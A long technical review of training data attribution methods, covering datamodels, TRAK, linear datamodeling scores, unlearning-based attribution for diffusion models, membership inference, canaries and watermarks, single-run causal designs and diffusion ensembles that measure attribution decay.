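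With the data 1, 2 and 6, the three possible pairs have means of 1.5, 3.5 and 4. Adding contributions of 0.5, 1 and 3 reproduces these means exactly (with $\beta_0=0$). For the full set, however, the contributions add up to 4.5 although the mean is 3, because each number contributes half its value to the mean of a pair but only a third to the mean of all three. A datamodel fitted to models that each used half the data may therefore misjudge what an example does in the full dataset. Adding also fails when examples interact. Removing one of two recordings of the same song may change little, while removing both changes a lot. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows that summing individual scores can lose such joint effects, which nonlinear datamodels can keep.

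TRAK, which Park and others introduced in 2023, estimates the same sort of additive prediction from far fewer models. It assumes that, near its final parameters, the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients. For a classifier, the score of example $k$ is

$$\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_k)\,(1-p_k).$$

In this formula, $\phi$ is the gradient of the model's log-odds for the right answer, compressed by a random projection to a few thousand numbers. $\Phi$ stacks these compressed gradients for the whole training set, and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives the right answer for $z_k$. The formula closely resembles an influence function, with $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ in place of the Hessian. Vary and colleagues compressed each gradient to 20,480 numbers for a small image classifier, and averaged over models each trained on a random half of the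 data. Most of the computation goes into calculating one gradient per example for each of these models.

Diffusion models have no correct answer whose log-odds can be measured, so versions of TRAK for image generators use the denoising loss or a similar quantity. This loss depends on how much noise is added to the image during training and on the particular noise drawn, so the gradients have to be averaged over many random draws. Georgiev and colleagues adapted TRAK in this way to attribute single denoising steps, and two later variants, D-TRAK and the diffusion attribution score (DAS), have become standard baselines.

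### Checking estimates against retrained models

Chance easily hides the effect of removing a single example, as *RL-IF* (2026) notes for reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore usually remove many examples at once and calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and others also introduced in 2023. They draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, train a model on each and measure its behaviour $f(S_j)$ for a query. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores $s_i$ for the examples in it:

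$$g(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i.$$

The LDS is Spearman's correlation between the predictions $g(S_j)$ and the results $f(S_j)$, averaged over queries. An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models in exactly the right order, and random scores would give an LDS of 0.

The LDS compares only the order, so it cannot detect errors of scale. In the example of the mean, influence functions underestimate the effect of deleting half the numbers by a factor of two. The factor is the same whichever half is deleted, so influence functions would still score a perfect 1. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to show them on the same graph as MAGIC's.

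The check takes a lot of computing. It typically requires hundreds or even thousands of retrainings, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025). Vary and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 300 subsets with 40 random seeds each, which makes 12,000 models. Chance also lowers the score. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the variance between seeds to the variance between subsets, and the researcher averages $R$ seeds per subset, the measured correlation is about

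$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. For the image classifier, where $\lambda$ was 3.43, even a perfect method would get only about 0.77 with the usual five seeds and 0.48 with one. Low published scores can therefore be partly the fault of the test. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it, which gives the five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also remove a bias that comes from using few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it.

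| Model | Method | Data left out | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | MAGIC | 1% | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | MAGIC | 1% | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | EK-FAC, average of ten models | 50% | 0.46 |
| 152-million-parameter language model, 100 steps of training | MAGIC | Random blocks of text | 0.86–0.99 |
| 86-million-parameter language model, whole training run | MAGIC with clipping | Random blocks of text | 0.17–0.22 |

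The first two results are from Ilyas and Engstrom, and the third is from Vary and colleagues. They aren't directly comparable, because removing half the data is a much harder test of a straight-line approximation than removing 1%. MAGIC's scores fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data. In the 1% tests, earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and no better than chance on Gemma. They probably scored lower partly because these tests concerned one specific run, while TRAK and EK-FAC are better suited to predicting the average over runs.

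The last two rows suggest that near-perfect scores depend on short training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic and applied MAGIC to them. When they went back through all 30,518 steps of one run, the sensitivity grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$. The usual 32-bit number format only holds values up to about $3\times10^{38}$, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Capping the sensitivity as it passed backwards made every score finite, but their agreement with retraining was still indistinguishable from chance.

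MAGIC worked well over windows of 100 steps, including while the model was learning to do multi-step arithmetic, but its ranking of individual blocks of text applied only to the run it came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across types of text did carry over between runs. For example, worked examples of arithmetic made up more than twice their overall share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. For models trained from scratch, this is fairly strong evidence that claims about kinds of data are safer than claims about single items.

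### Unlearning in place of retraining

Instead of calculating what a model without certain data would be like, one can try to make one. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had been absent from its training. Murata and colleagues released GUDA, which does this for whole groups of pictures, in January 2026. It makes one unlearned model per group $k$ and scores a generated picture $x$ by

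$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{\text{full}})-\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{-k}),$$

where ELBO is the lower bound on the picture's log-probability and $\theta_{-k}$ is the model after unlearning the group. The unlearned models are reusable, so each new picture only needs evaluating under each of them.

To make a model unlearn cats, for example, GUDA adds noise to a picture of a cat, as in ordinary training, but trains the model to denoise it towards similar pictures in the remaining groups. It gives more weight to the pictures that are more likely to have produced the noisy one. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for the remaining groups close to what they were. Murata and colleagues show that a full version of this objective equals, on average, training on the remaining data alone. Their practical version leaves out a correction and considers only the nearest pictures, so experiments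 are needed to check whether it matches retraining.

They tested GUDA on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training one model on everything and ten more from scratch, each with a different class missing. For 2,048 generated pictures, GUDA identified the same most influential class as retraining did 72.7% of the time. The figure was 71.6% for DAS, 66.2% for CLIP similarity, 60.9% for D-TRAK and 11.8% for TRAK, where guessing would give 10%. GUDA's lead over DAS is about the size of the sampling error, so its main advantage is speed. It took about 2 hours, compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining. It recovered the rest of the ranking poorly, with an average correlation of 0.265. Using a different unlearning technique reduced GUDA's agreement with retraining on the top class from 72.7% to 61.9%.

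In text-to-image models, removing a style from the training data also removes the prompts that describe it. GUDA therefore keeps the content of the prompt, replaces the description of the style with that of another style, and trains the model to respond to the old prompt as it would to the new one. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 artistic styles and evaluated 16 of them. GUDA and retraining identified the same style as most influential for 45.6% of 320 pictures, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity and about 6% for guessing. This is a clearer improvement, but GUDA was only about five times as fast as retraining, because the retraining was itself just fine-tuning.

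Making an unlearned model for each of millions of training examples would take far too long. Mirrored unlearning instead unlearns the generated picture and checks which training pictures the model then reconstructs less well, so one act of unlearning can score the whole training set. The influence-function formula suggests why this could work. If the behaviour is the loss on the query, the formula multiplies the gradients for the query and the training example with $H^{-1}$ between them, and swapping the two examples gives the same number. This symmetry holds only for tiny changes near a minimum. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) accept that the reversed effect does not establish a causal relation, and rely on earlier evidence that it correlates with the effect of unlearning the training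 example.

Their method, MUCS, was developed at Sony AI and appeared in May 2026. It continues training on the original data while pushing up the loss on the generated picture. It stops when that loss reaches 95% of what a model with random parameters would have, which limits the damage to everything else the model has learned. For each training picture, it then compares the loss before unlearning, $L_1$, with the loss afterwards, $L_2$:

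$$\frac{L_2-L_1}{|L_2|+|L_1|+\epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. MUCS averages this ratio over 100 noise samples and uses the same 100 for both models and all the training pictures. Using different noise each time lowered performance by 19%, because random differences between noise samples can obscure the effect of unlearning.

Serrà and colleagues rejected the LDS and tested each method by deleting the training pictures it ranked highest. They generated 20 pictures, deleted the 2% of the training data with the highest scores for each one (up to 40% in total), retrained the model from scratch, and generated the pictures again from the same seeds. They did this six times and compared the changes with those caused by deleting random data. The results below are roughly the probability that a picture changed more after targeted deletion than after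 random deletion, averaged over four similarity measures, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench10 (paintings) | COCO (captioned photos) | Minutes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 | 23–57 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 41–114 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 | 36–101 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 | Under 1 |
| Earlier unlearning method (2024) | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 36–88 |

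MUCS did best on all three datasets. On COCO, though, its lead was small, and CLIP similarity did as well as DAS in a tiny fraction of the time. The retrained models confirm that the chosen pictures mattered as a group. But 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 pictures, so the test gives little information about whether the first picture on the list mattered more than the five-hundredth, or mattered at all.

GUDA and MUCS were tested on images. In 2025, Choi and others adapted the earlier unlearning method in the last row of the table to a text-to-music model. The original method's results on images were close to chance, which is a reason for caution about the results on songs, although the method may perform differently on music. For text, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes two copies of a language model, trains one towards the generated text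 and the other away from it, and ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. It uses the absolute difference, so the ranking doesn't separate examples that supported the text from examples that worked against it.

### Tracing facts in language models

Researchers studying large language models often use a test that takes less compute than the LDS. They teach a model something that only certain documents contain and check whether an attribution method ranks those documents first. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. BM25,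 a standard search formula that only matches words, did well throughout.

This fall doesn't necessarily mean that the methods estimated the leave-one-out effect badly. If 50 documents contain the same fact, deleting one of them probably changes very little, so an accurate score for each would be close to zero. But TRAK's success rate fell to almost zero when Yu and colleagues added documents that imitated the wording of the question but had nothing to do with the answer, which is harder to excuse.

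They trace much of the problem to the gradient of the usual loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

When a model gives a token a 99% probability, the gradient of the token's log-probability is only 1% of the gradient of its log-odds. The few words that state a fact therefore add almost nothing to a document's score if the model has learned them well, and the score mostly reflects the rest of the document. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with misleading documents, this raised the success rate of plain gradient comparison from 1% to 100%.

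The factor $1-p$ belongs in the influence-function derivation because a little more training on something the model already knows changes little. But leaving it out seems to bring the score closer to what the document originally taught the model. Retraining experiments partly support this change. On a separate benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues tested three methods by retraining without the top-ranked documents. Switching to log-odds, which removes the factor, improved the results for all three, by up to 4.9 times.

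Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar test on pretraining, using GPT-2-type models and up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model with the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact and one without them, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. For larger models, they cite a 2025 study by Ruis and others that applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting the relevant fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Without retraining models of that size, it is hard to tell whether EK-FAC missed the documents that mattered or the models had learned the facts from something else.

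## Can influence be identified from a single training run?

The largest models are usually trained only once, and nobody will train another just to measure the influence of a few documents. But at any point in a single run, the model has trained on some passages and not others. If the passages used so far were chosen at random, the unused ones can help estimate how the model would have handled the used ones without training on them. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) describe this as emulating several experiments in one run. They warn that it saves computation but relies on assumptions that are often hidden and sometimes untestable.

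### Comparing a batch with held-out text

Lesci and colleagues use this approach to measure memorisation. A language model trains on one batch of passages at a time, and they treat training on a batch like giving a drug to a group of patients. Let $Y_c(g)$ be the log-probability that the model gives a passage at checkpoint $c$ if it trained on the passage at step $g$, and $Y_c(\infty)$ the log-probability if it never trained on it. The estimand is the average effect on the passages in the batch:

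$$\tau_{g,c}=\mathbb{E}_g\big[Y_c(g)-Y_c(\infty)\big].$$

Anyone with the checkpoint can measure the first term. The second is counterfactual, so Lesci and colleagues estimate it from held-out passages, which the developer set aside and never used for training. If $\mathbb{E}_g$ is an average over the batch and $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ an average over the held-out passages, the assumptions that can justify this are:

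- Random assignment: chance decides which passages go into the batch and which stay out, so without training both groups would have the same average, $\mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(\infty)]=\mathbb{E}_\infty[Y_c(\infty)]$.
- Parallel trends: the groups may start at different levels, but without training on the batch both would change by the same amount, $\mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(\infty)-Y_{g-1}(\infty)]=\mathbb{E}_\infty[Y_c(\infty)-Y_{g-1}(\infty)]$.
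- No anticipation: training on the batch has no effect before it happens, $\mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(g)]=\mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(\infty)]$.

Random assignment is enough by itself, because it allows a simple subtraction of the held-out average from the batch average. But it fails if the developer removed duplicates from the training data and not from the held-out data, or held out unusually difficult passages. Difference-in-differences, a standard design in economics, needs only the other two assumptions. By parallel trends, the batch's missing average equals its average just before training plus the change in the held-out passages:

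$$\mathbb{E}_g[Y_c(\infty)]=\mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(\infty)]+\mathbb{E}_\infty[Y_c(\infty)-Y_{g-1}(\infty)].$$

By no anticipation, the first term on the right equals $\mathbb{E}_g[Y_{g-1}(g)]$, which is measurable. Substituting this into the estimand gives

$$\tau_{g,c}=\mathbb{E}_g\big[Y_c(g)-Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\mathbb{E}_\infty\big[Y_c(\infty)-Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big],$$

which is the batch's gain minus the held-out passages' gain. Here is an example with invented log-probabilities:

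| Passages | Before training on the batch | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −5,000 | −4,980 | 20 |
| Held-out | −5,100 | −5,094 | 6 |

After training, the difference between the batch and the held-out passages is 114, but 100 of that existed before training because the held-out passages are harder. The batch gained 20 during training, while the held-out passages, which the model never trained on, gained 6. Under the parallel trends assumption, the batch would also have gained 6 if the model had not trained on it, so the effect of training on the batch is 14.

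The no-anticipation assumption looks safe, since training cannot use a passage before reaching it, regardless of when the passage was written. The parallel-trends assumption is riskier. If the batch were mostly computer code and the held-out passages mostly news, and the model was already improving faster on code, the calculation would wrongly attribute that difference to the batch.

### What the design found, and a check with a second model

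Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training data and checkpoints are public. They measured about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones. Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the researchers treated all the training data between two consecutive checkpoints as one batch.

The immediate effect of training on a passage followed the learning rate, so it was larger early in training. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest retained nothing measurable. The remaining effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model saw the passage. By the end of the first pass through the data, many batches no longer had a detectable effect, and the most recent batches had the largest effects. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted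 from the 410-million-parameter model.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage late in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the original data order but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They could then compare their model with the institute's released one, which was otherwise trained on the same data. The documents came in 7,814 pairs, matched on source, length and how well the model already predicted them, and they flipped a coin to choose which one of each pair to insert.

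Before the model reached an inserted document, the average difference between inserted documents and their partners stayed within 0.0011 nats per token of zero, as the no-anticipation assumption requires. (A nat is the unit of natural log-probability, and a gain of 0.01 nats per token makes each token about 1% more likely.) For documents new to the model that it saw only once, the average effect at the end was 0.0221 nats per token.

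Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps had an initial effect of 0.0843, of which 21% remained at the end of training. Those inserted after step 20,000 had an initial effect of 0.0217, of which 82% remained. Both groups therefore ended at about 0.018, and someone with only the finished model would have concluded that it forgets nothing. Banaei and colleagues attribute the coincidence to a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, and don't expect it under other schedules. The Pythia models' different schedule is probably why they remembered recent passages best.

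### What an average cannot show

The effect of 14 in the example is an average over passages. If the sample has 100 passages, the effect could be 14 for each one, or 1,400 for one passage and zero for the other 99. Lesci and colleagues state that they can make causal claims only about groups. A songwriter could therefore learn that the model memorised the songs in a batch on average, but not whether it memorised theirs.

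The design also measures only how well the model predicts the passages it trained on. Each passage has its own log-probability, so passages the model has already used can be compared with passages it hasn't. A generated chorus has only one log-probability at each checkpoint, and every song in the training set may have affected it. That log-probability might jump when the model reaches a particular song, but the model trains on about a million other passages between two saved Pythia checkpoints. There is also no identical chorus that the song could not have influenced to compare with this one.

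### When training on one passage changes another

A single-run comparison also assumes no interference, meaning that training on one example doesn't change the outcome for another. König and colleagues write this as

$$Y_i(a_1,\dots,a_n)=Y_i(a_i),$$

where $a_j$ records whether the model trained on example $j$. The outcome for example $i$ may depend on its own treatment but not on anyone else's. This is often reasonable in a drug trial, because one patient's pill rarely affects another patient. König and colleagues regard the assumption as strained in a neural network, where all the examples share parameters, and note that the literature has discussed it very little.

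Read literally, the assumption is false, because the held-out passages gained 6 only because the model learned from other passages. The subtraction can still be valid if the other passages help both groups equally, but the answer depends on what one imagines removing. Suppose 2 of the 6 came from the batch. If the model had trained on all of the batch except one passage, that passage would still have gained about 6, so the effect of a single passage is 14. Without the whole batch, the passages would have gained only 4, so the effect of the batch is 16.

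In the OLMo experiment, this spillover was larger than the direct effect. Most of the inserted text was physics, mathematics and computer science papers from the arXiv repository. Inserting a paper raised its log-probability by 0.0232 nats per token more than its partner's. But the partners, which the model never saw, gained 0.0421 compared with the twin. Nearly two thirds of an inserted paper's total gain therefore came from elsewhere, presumably from the other inserted papers. Chance differences between runs are an unlikely explanation, since two of the institute's own runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average. Unseen Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107, and unseen posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, gained 0.0066. A publisher whose whole catalogue went into training could have a much larger effect than the sum of its papers' individual effects.

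This seems at odds with the ten experiments of Bordt and Pawelczyk, which barely interfered with one another. Their test, which continues training from an existing checkpoint with different experiments included, did detect known dependencies between language benchmarks, so it can detect at least some interference. The results probably differ because their experiments had little in common (invented facts, arithmetic puzzles and hidden triggers, for example), whereas scientific papers share vocabulary, layout and subject matter. If so, interference is worst among similar works, which are also the most important ones to tell apart when attributing outputs.

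Privacy researchers have the same problem when they measure how much a model reveals about its training data. They toss a coin to decide whether each of many test examples goes into a single run, then see how well they can guess which ones went in. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows that interference between the examples is the main limit on these audits. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses influence functions to pick examples that interfere less with one another. This improves the audits, but they remain weaker than audits that train many models.

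### Why outsiders cannot use later works as a comparison

Banaei and colleagues could choose their comparison documents by coin flip because they controlled the training. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book has access only to the finished model. The usual approach is a membership test, which checks whether the model predicts the book's text suspiciously well. The threshold for suspicion depends on the false positive rate, the probability that the test flags a model that was not trained on the book. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders cannot establish this rate, because they would need versions of the model trained without the book.

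A common substitute is to run the test on works published after the company collected its data, which the model cannot have seen. But newer works mention newer events and may differ in topic and style, so a model could predict the older works better without having trained on any of them. Banaei and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers with no access to the model distinguished the older works from the newer ones better than the best published membership tests did.

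Comparing works published closer together in time helps a little. Other researchers compared arXiv papers from the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after, and simple classifiers couldn't tell them apart. However, this covers only works that appeared just before the cutoff, which had little time to spread across the web. The company may also have stopped collecting from arXiv much earlier, in which case none of these works are in the training data.

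Another proposal is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to its unpublished drafts. The published version is probably better written, which may itself make it more probable. Zhang and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, that publishing a work changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and was as likely to choose "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter". A company removes every excerpt of the books from its data and trains a model. The model will still assign the text a higher probability with the name "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because its training data includes encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. To get the false positive rate right, someone would have to replace the name everywhere on the web, work out everything else that would have changed, and retrain. The higher probability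 is evidence that publishing the books influenced the model, but not that the model was trained on them.

### How much evidence a fair comparison contains

Since 2025, researchers have built fairer comparisons, and most tests do poorly on them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches works inside and outside the training set on quality, date and vocabulary, according to Banaei and colleagues. The best test on it reached an AUC of 0.68, which means it scored a random training work above a random outside work 68% of the time. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Banaei and colleagues also matched their pairs on difficulty, and tests that used only the finished model then scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

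Comparison with the twin raised the AUC to 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If one candidate in 500 were really in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and with eight copies of a paper the test caught 79%. It also caught 52% of short StackExchange posts after a single exposure, when the threshold was set using other posts on the same site.

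Groups of documents are far easier to detect than single documents. With the twin as a reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. Outsiders don't have a twin, and using a version of the model from before the final stage as the reference raised the number to 87 pairs. More documents do not make up for a bad comparison. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted with unseen StackExchange posts, the test classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. An organisation that represents many authors may therefore have a better case than any of its members, if it can find suitable works for comparison.

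*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) compares the model's confidence about a picture with its confidence about similar pictures, instead of training extra models for comparison. If the model is much more confident about the picture than about these neighbours, the picture was probably in the training set. On small image classifiers, this worked better than earlier single-model tests and closed much of the gap to tests that train extra models. The method assumes that the model's confidence changes smoothly between similar pictures. The neighbours must be close enough to be equally difficult, but not so close that memorising the original also raises the model's confidence about them, and the right distance varies from picture to picture. A company auditing its own model might accept these limitations, but the test would not meet the standard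 of proof in the 2024 paper, which Zhang and Tramèr also co-wrote.

*MGI* (2026) reports that membership tests also systematically misclassify a model's own generated images as training images, because the model assigns unusually high probability to both. Attribution methods often misclassify training images as generated.

### Making the comparison before publication

Authors can avoid the problem if they plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article, perhaps in hidden text that only web crawlers will read. A random string planted for this purpose is called a canary. Later, the site checks how probable the model finds the published number and ranks it among all the numbers that it could have drawn. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible numbers and the model has never met the chosen one, every number in $\mathcal{X}$ had the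 same chance of being the chosen one. Only $k$ of them can occupy the top $k$ places, so

$$\text{false positive rate}\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

A randomly drawn number would rank in the top thousand out of a billion by chance only one time in a million. This inference doesn't require knowledge of the other training data or a second model. It does require that the number was drawn at random and had no effect on what anyone else wrote, so it should be meaningless. (If another site copied the page with its hidden text, the canary could also reach the model that way.) The main practical difficulties are that the model may barely memorise a string it saw once, and that a developer who strips out hidden text will remove the canary. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, canaries made of rare tokens were the easiest to memorise, and repeating one 16 times doubled its measured privacy risk.

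A watermark spreads the random choice throughout the text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the publisher's software slightly favours the green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text learns the same preference. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this preference with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The method suits text that a computer writes or rephrases, but novelists may not want software to choose their words.

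Extraction needs no advance planning. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long and unusual passage word for word, the match is unlikely to be chance. Zhang and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Lesci and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence relies on the assumption that the model could not have produced the passage without training on it. The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that this assumption is unsafe for any particular copy. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated a related experiment, the model completed verbatim 74.4% of sequences that did not appear verbatim in its training data. Extraction is good evidence that the model trained on the passage or on something very close to it, but it cannot identify the source.

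Training already contains some randomness that a developer can use in the same way. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use two facts: developers shuffle their data, and models memorize later examples better. If a rival's model predicts a developer's examples better the later they came in the developer's shuffled order, it almost certainly derives from the developer's model, because that order would not affect a model trained independently. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and in all but six cases the probability of such a correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. A Pythia model trained separately on nearly the same text showed almost no correlation. The method can show that a model descends from a particular training run, but it doesn't help an author,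 whose work could be in the data for both that run and an independent one.

### Marks that reappear in the output

Canaries can show that a model trained on a work, but not that the work affected a given output. *ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024) tries to trace individual generated images to concepts in the training data. It groups the training pictures by concept, such as artist, style or kind of object, and adds a different invisible 160-bit watermark to the pictures in each group. After a diffusion model is trained on the marked pictures, a separate decoder reads the bits in each generated picture, and ProMark credits the concept with the closest watermark.

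ProMark is accurate by its own measure. At the watermark strength Asnani and colleagues recommend, it identified the correct painter out of 23 for 97% of pictures, compared with 78% for CLIP similarity. With 65,536 concepts and only 24 pictures of each, it was still right 82% of the time. Reading a watermark takes a few milliseconds. Asnani and colleagues conclude that ProMark demonstrates causation, which similarity only suggests.

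Their own experiments give reasons to doubt this. In most of the tests, they took a real picture that the model had not trained on, added noise, let the model restore it and checked whether the mark matched the picture's category. This measures whether the model labels a picture correctly, not whether the training pictures behind the label affected the output, and they never retrained the model without a concept to find out. The marks also don't carry over into the output on their own. The model learns to reproduce them because an extra term in its loss rewards this, and without that term accuracy fell from 100% to 2%.

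Another check tested whether the decoder was just reading a mark left over from the original picture. With 1,000 kinds of object as the concepts, accuracy was 95.6% when the original carried the right mark, 94.3% when it carried none and 94.0% when it carried the mark of a different concept. These results rule out leftover marks as the explanation, but they also suggest that the model has learned a rule such as "lizards get mark 417" and applies it to any lizard, wherever its knowledge of lizards came from. *TokenTrace* (2026), which presents a later system for marking several concepts at once, reports that a related method, CustomMark, has difficulty separating concepts that overlap in the picture.

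ProMark can also add marks by briefly fine-tuning an existing model. That model may already have been able to generate lizards before it was trained on any marked pictures. After fine-tuning, the lizards it generates carry the mark, and ProMark credits the owners of the marked pictures. Those pictures did cause the mark to appear, but to learn whether they also caused the lizard to appear, someone would have to train the model without them and prompt it for a lizard.

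## What happens to outputs when training data is actually removed?

Whether the marked pictures caused a lizard to appear depends on what the same generator would have produced without them. Dai and Gifford build image generators that let researchers test this kind of question without retraining. They proposed the design in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), developed it in their 2024 preprint, and published a larger study in August 2026, which MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) summarises. Their main finding is that the more data a generator trains on, the less any one image, artist or photographed person affects a given output. If the same is true of commercial generators, even an accurate leave-one-out method would find almost no effect in most pictures.

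### How a diffusion ensemble works

The generator is an ensemble of diffusion models. At each denoising step, every component predicts the noise in the picture, and the program averages the predictions. It can also leave out some components and average the rest. Each component trains on a different selection of "sources", Dai and Gifford's term for the units of training data that someone might want to remove.

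Every source has a binary code that determines which components train on it. If the first digit is 1, component 1 trains on the source, and so on. No two sources have the same code, but all the codes contain the same number of 1s. With four components and two 1s per code, there are six possible codes:

| Source | Code | Components that train on it | Components left after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
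| A | 1100 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 1010 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| C | 1001 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| D | 0110 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| E | 0101 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| F | 0011 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

To remove source A, the program switches off components 1 and 2. The other two components didn't train on A, so A can't affect the new picture through them. They still represent the other five sources: component 3 trained on B and D, component 4 on C and E, and both on F. In an ensemble of any size, removing one source leaves all the others represented because every source's code has the same number of 1s. B could disappear along with A only if every component that trained on B had also trained on A. Since the same number of components trained on each, A and B would then have identical codes, which the design rules out.

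A given number of components can cover the most sources when half the digits in each code are 1s. For four and 22 components, the limits are

$$\binom{4}{2}=6\qquad\text{and}\qquad\binom{22}{11}=705{,}432.$$

Leave-one-out retraining with 705,432 sources would take 705,433 training runs, while the ensemble takes 22. Adding two more components to the ensemble would raise the maximum number of sources to about 2.7 million.

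To test a picture, the program generates it once with all the components, then once more for each source with that source's components switched off. Every run starts from the same random noise. The remaining components do not change, so the comparison avoids the variation between training runs that makes ordinary leave-one-out results noisy. In the preprint, generating all the alternatives took up to a few days for the largest sets of 50,000 sources, and Dai and Gifford tested only six pictures from each of the two ensembles with that many sources.

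### Attribution decay

Let $y$ be a generated picture, $y_{-s}$ the picture that the ensemble generates without source $s$, and $d$ a measure of the distance between two pictures. The counterfactual radius of $y$ is the largest change that removing any single source can make:

$$r(y)=\max_s\, d(y,y_{-s}).$$

Dai and Gifford call a picture unattributable if its radius is zero, meaning that no single removal changes it. They found such cases by training an ensemble on handwritten digits made only of black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever of 190 groups of training digits was removed. That ensemble had 20 components, each trained on about a tenth of the data, so a removal switched off only two of them. This presumably made exact matches more likely than in the main experiments, where a removal switches off about half the ensemble.

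Exact matches are very unlikely in pictures with continuous colours, so the main experiments measure how the radius changes as the training set grows. It shrinks, and this is what Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. MIT describes the decline as an inverse power law, which means that each tenfold increase in the training set divides the typical radius by the same factor. The preprint and the 2026 study report similar experiments, but their numbers differ:

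| | Dai and Gifford, 2024 preprint | 2026 study, according to MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | 23 | 24 |
| Images per training set | 256 to 162,770 | 256 to more than 160,000 |
| Decline in pixel distance | Significant (p below $10^{-8}$) | Significant |
| Decline in perceptual distance | Significant for two of four measures | Significant |
| Models retrained without one image, plus controls | 385 per dataset | 1,282 |

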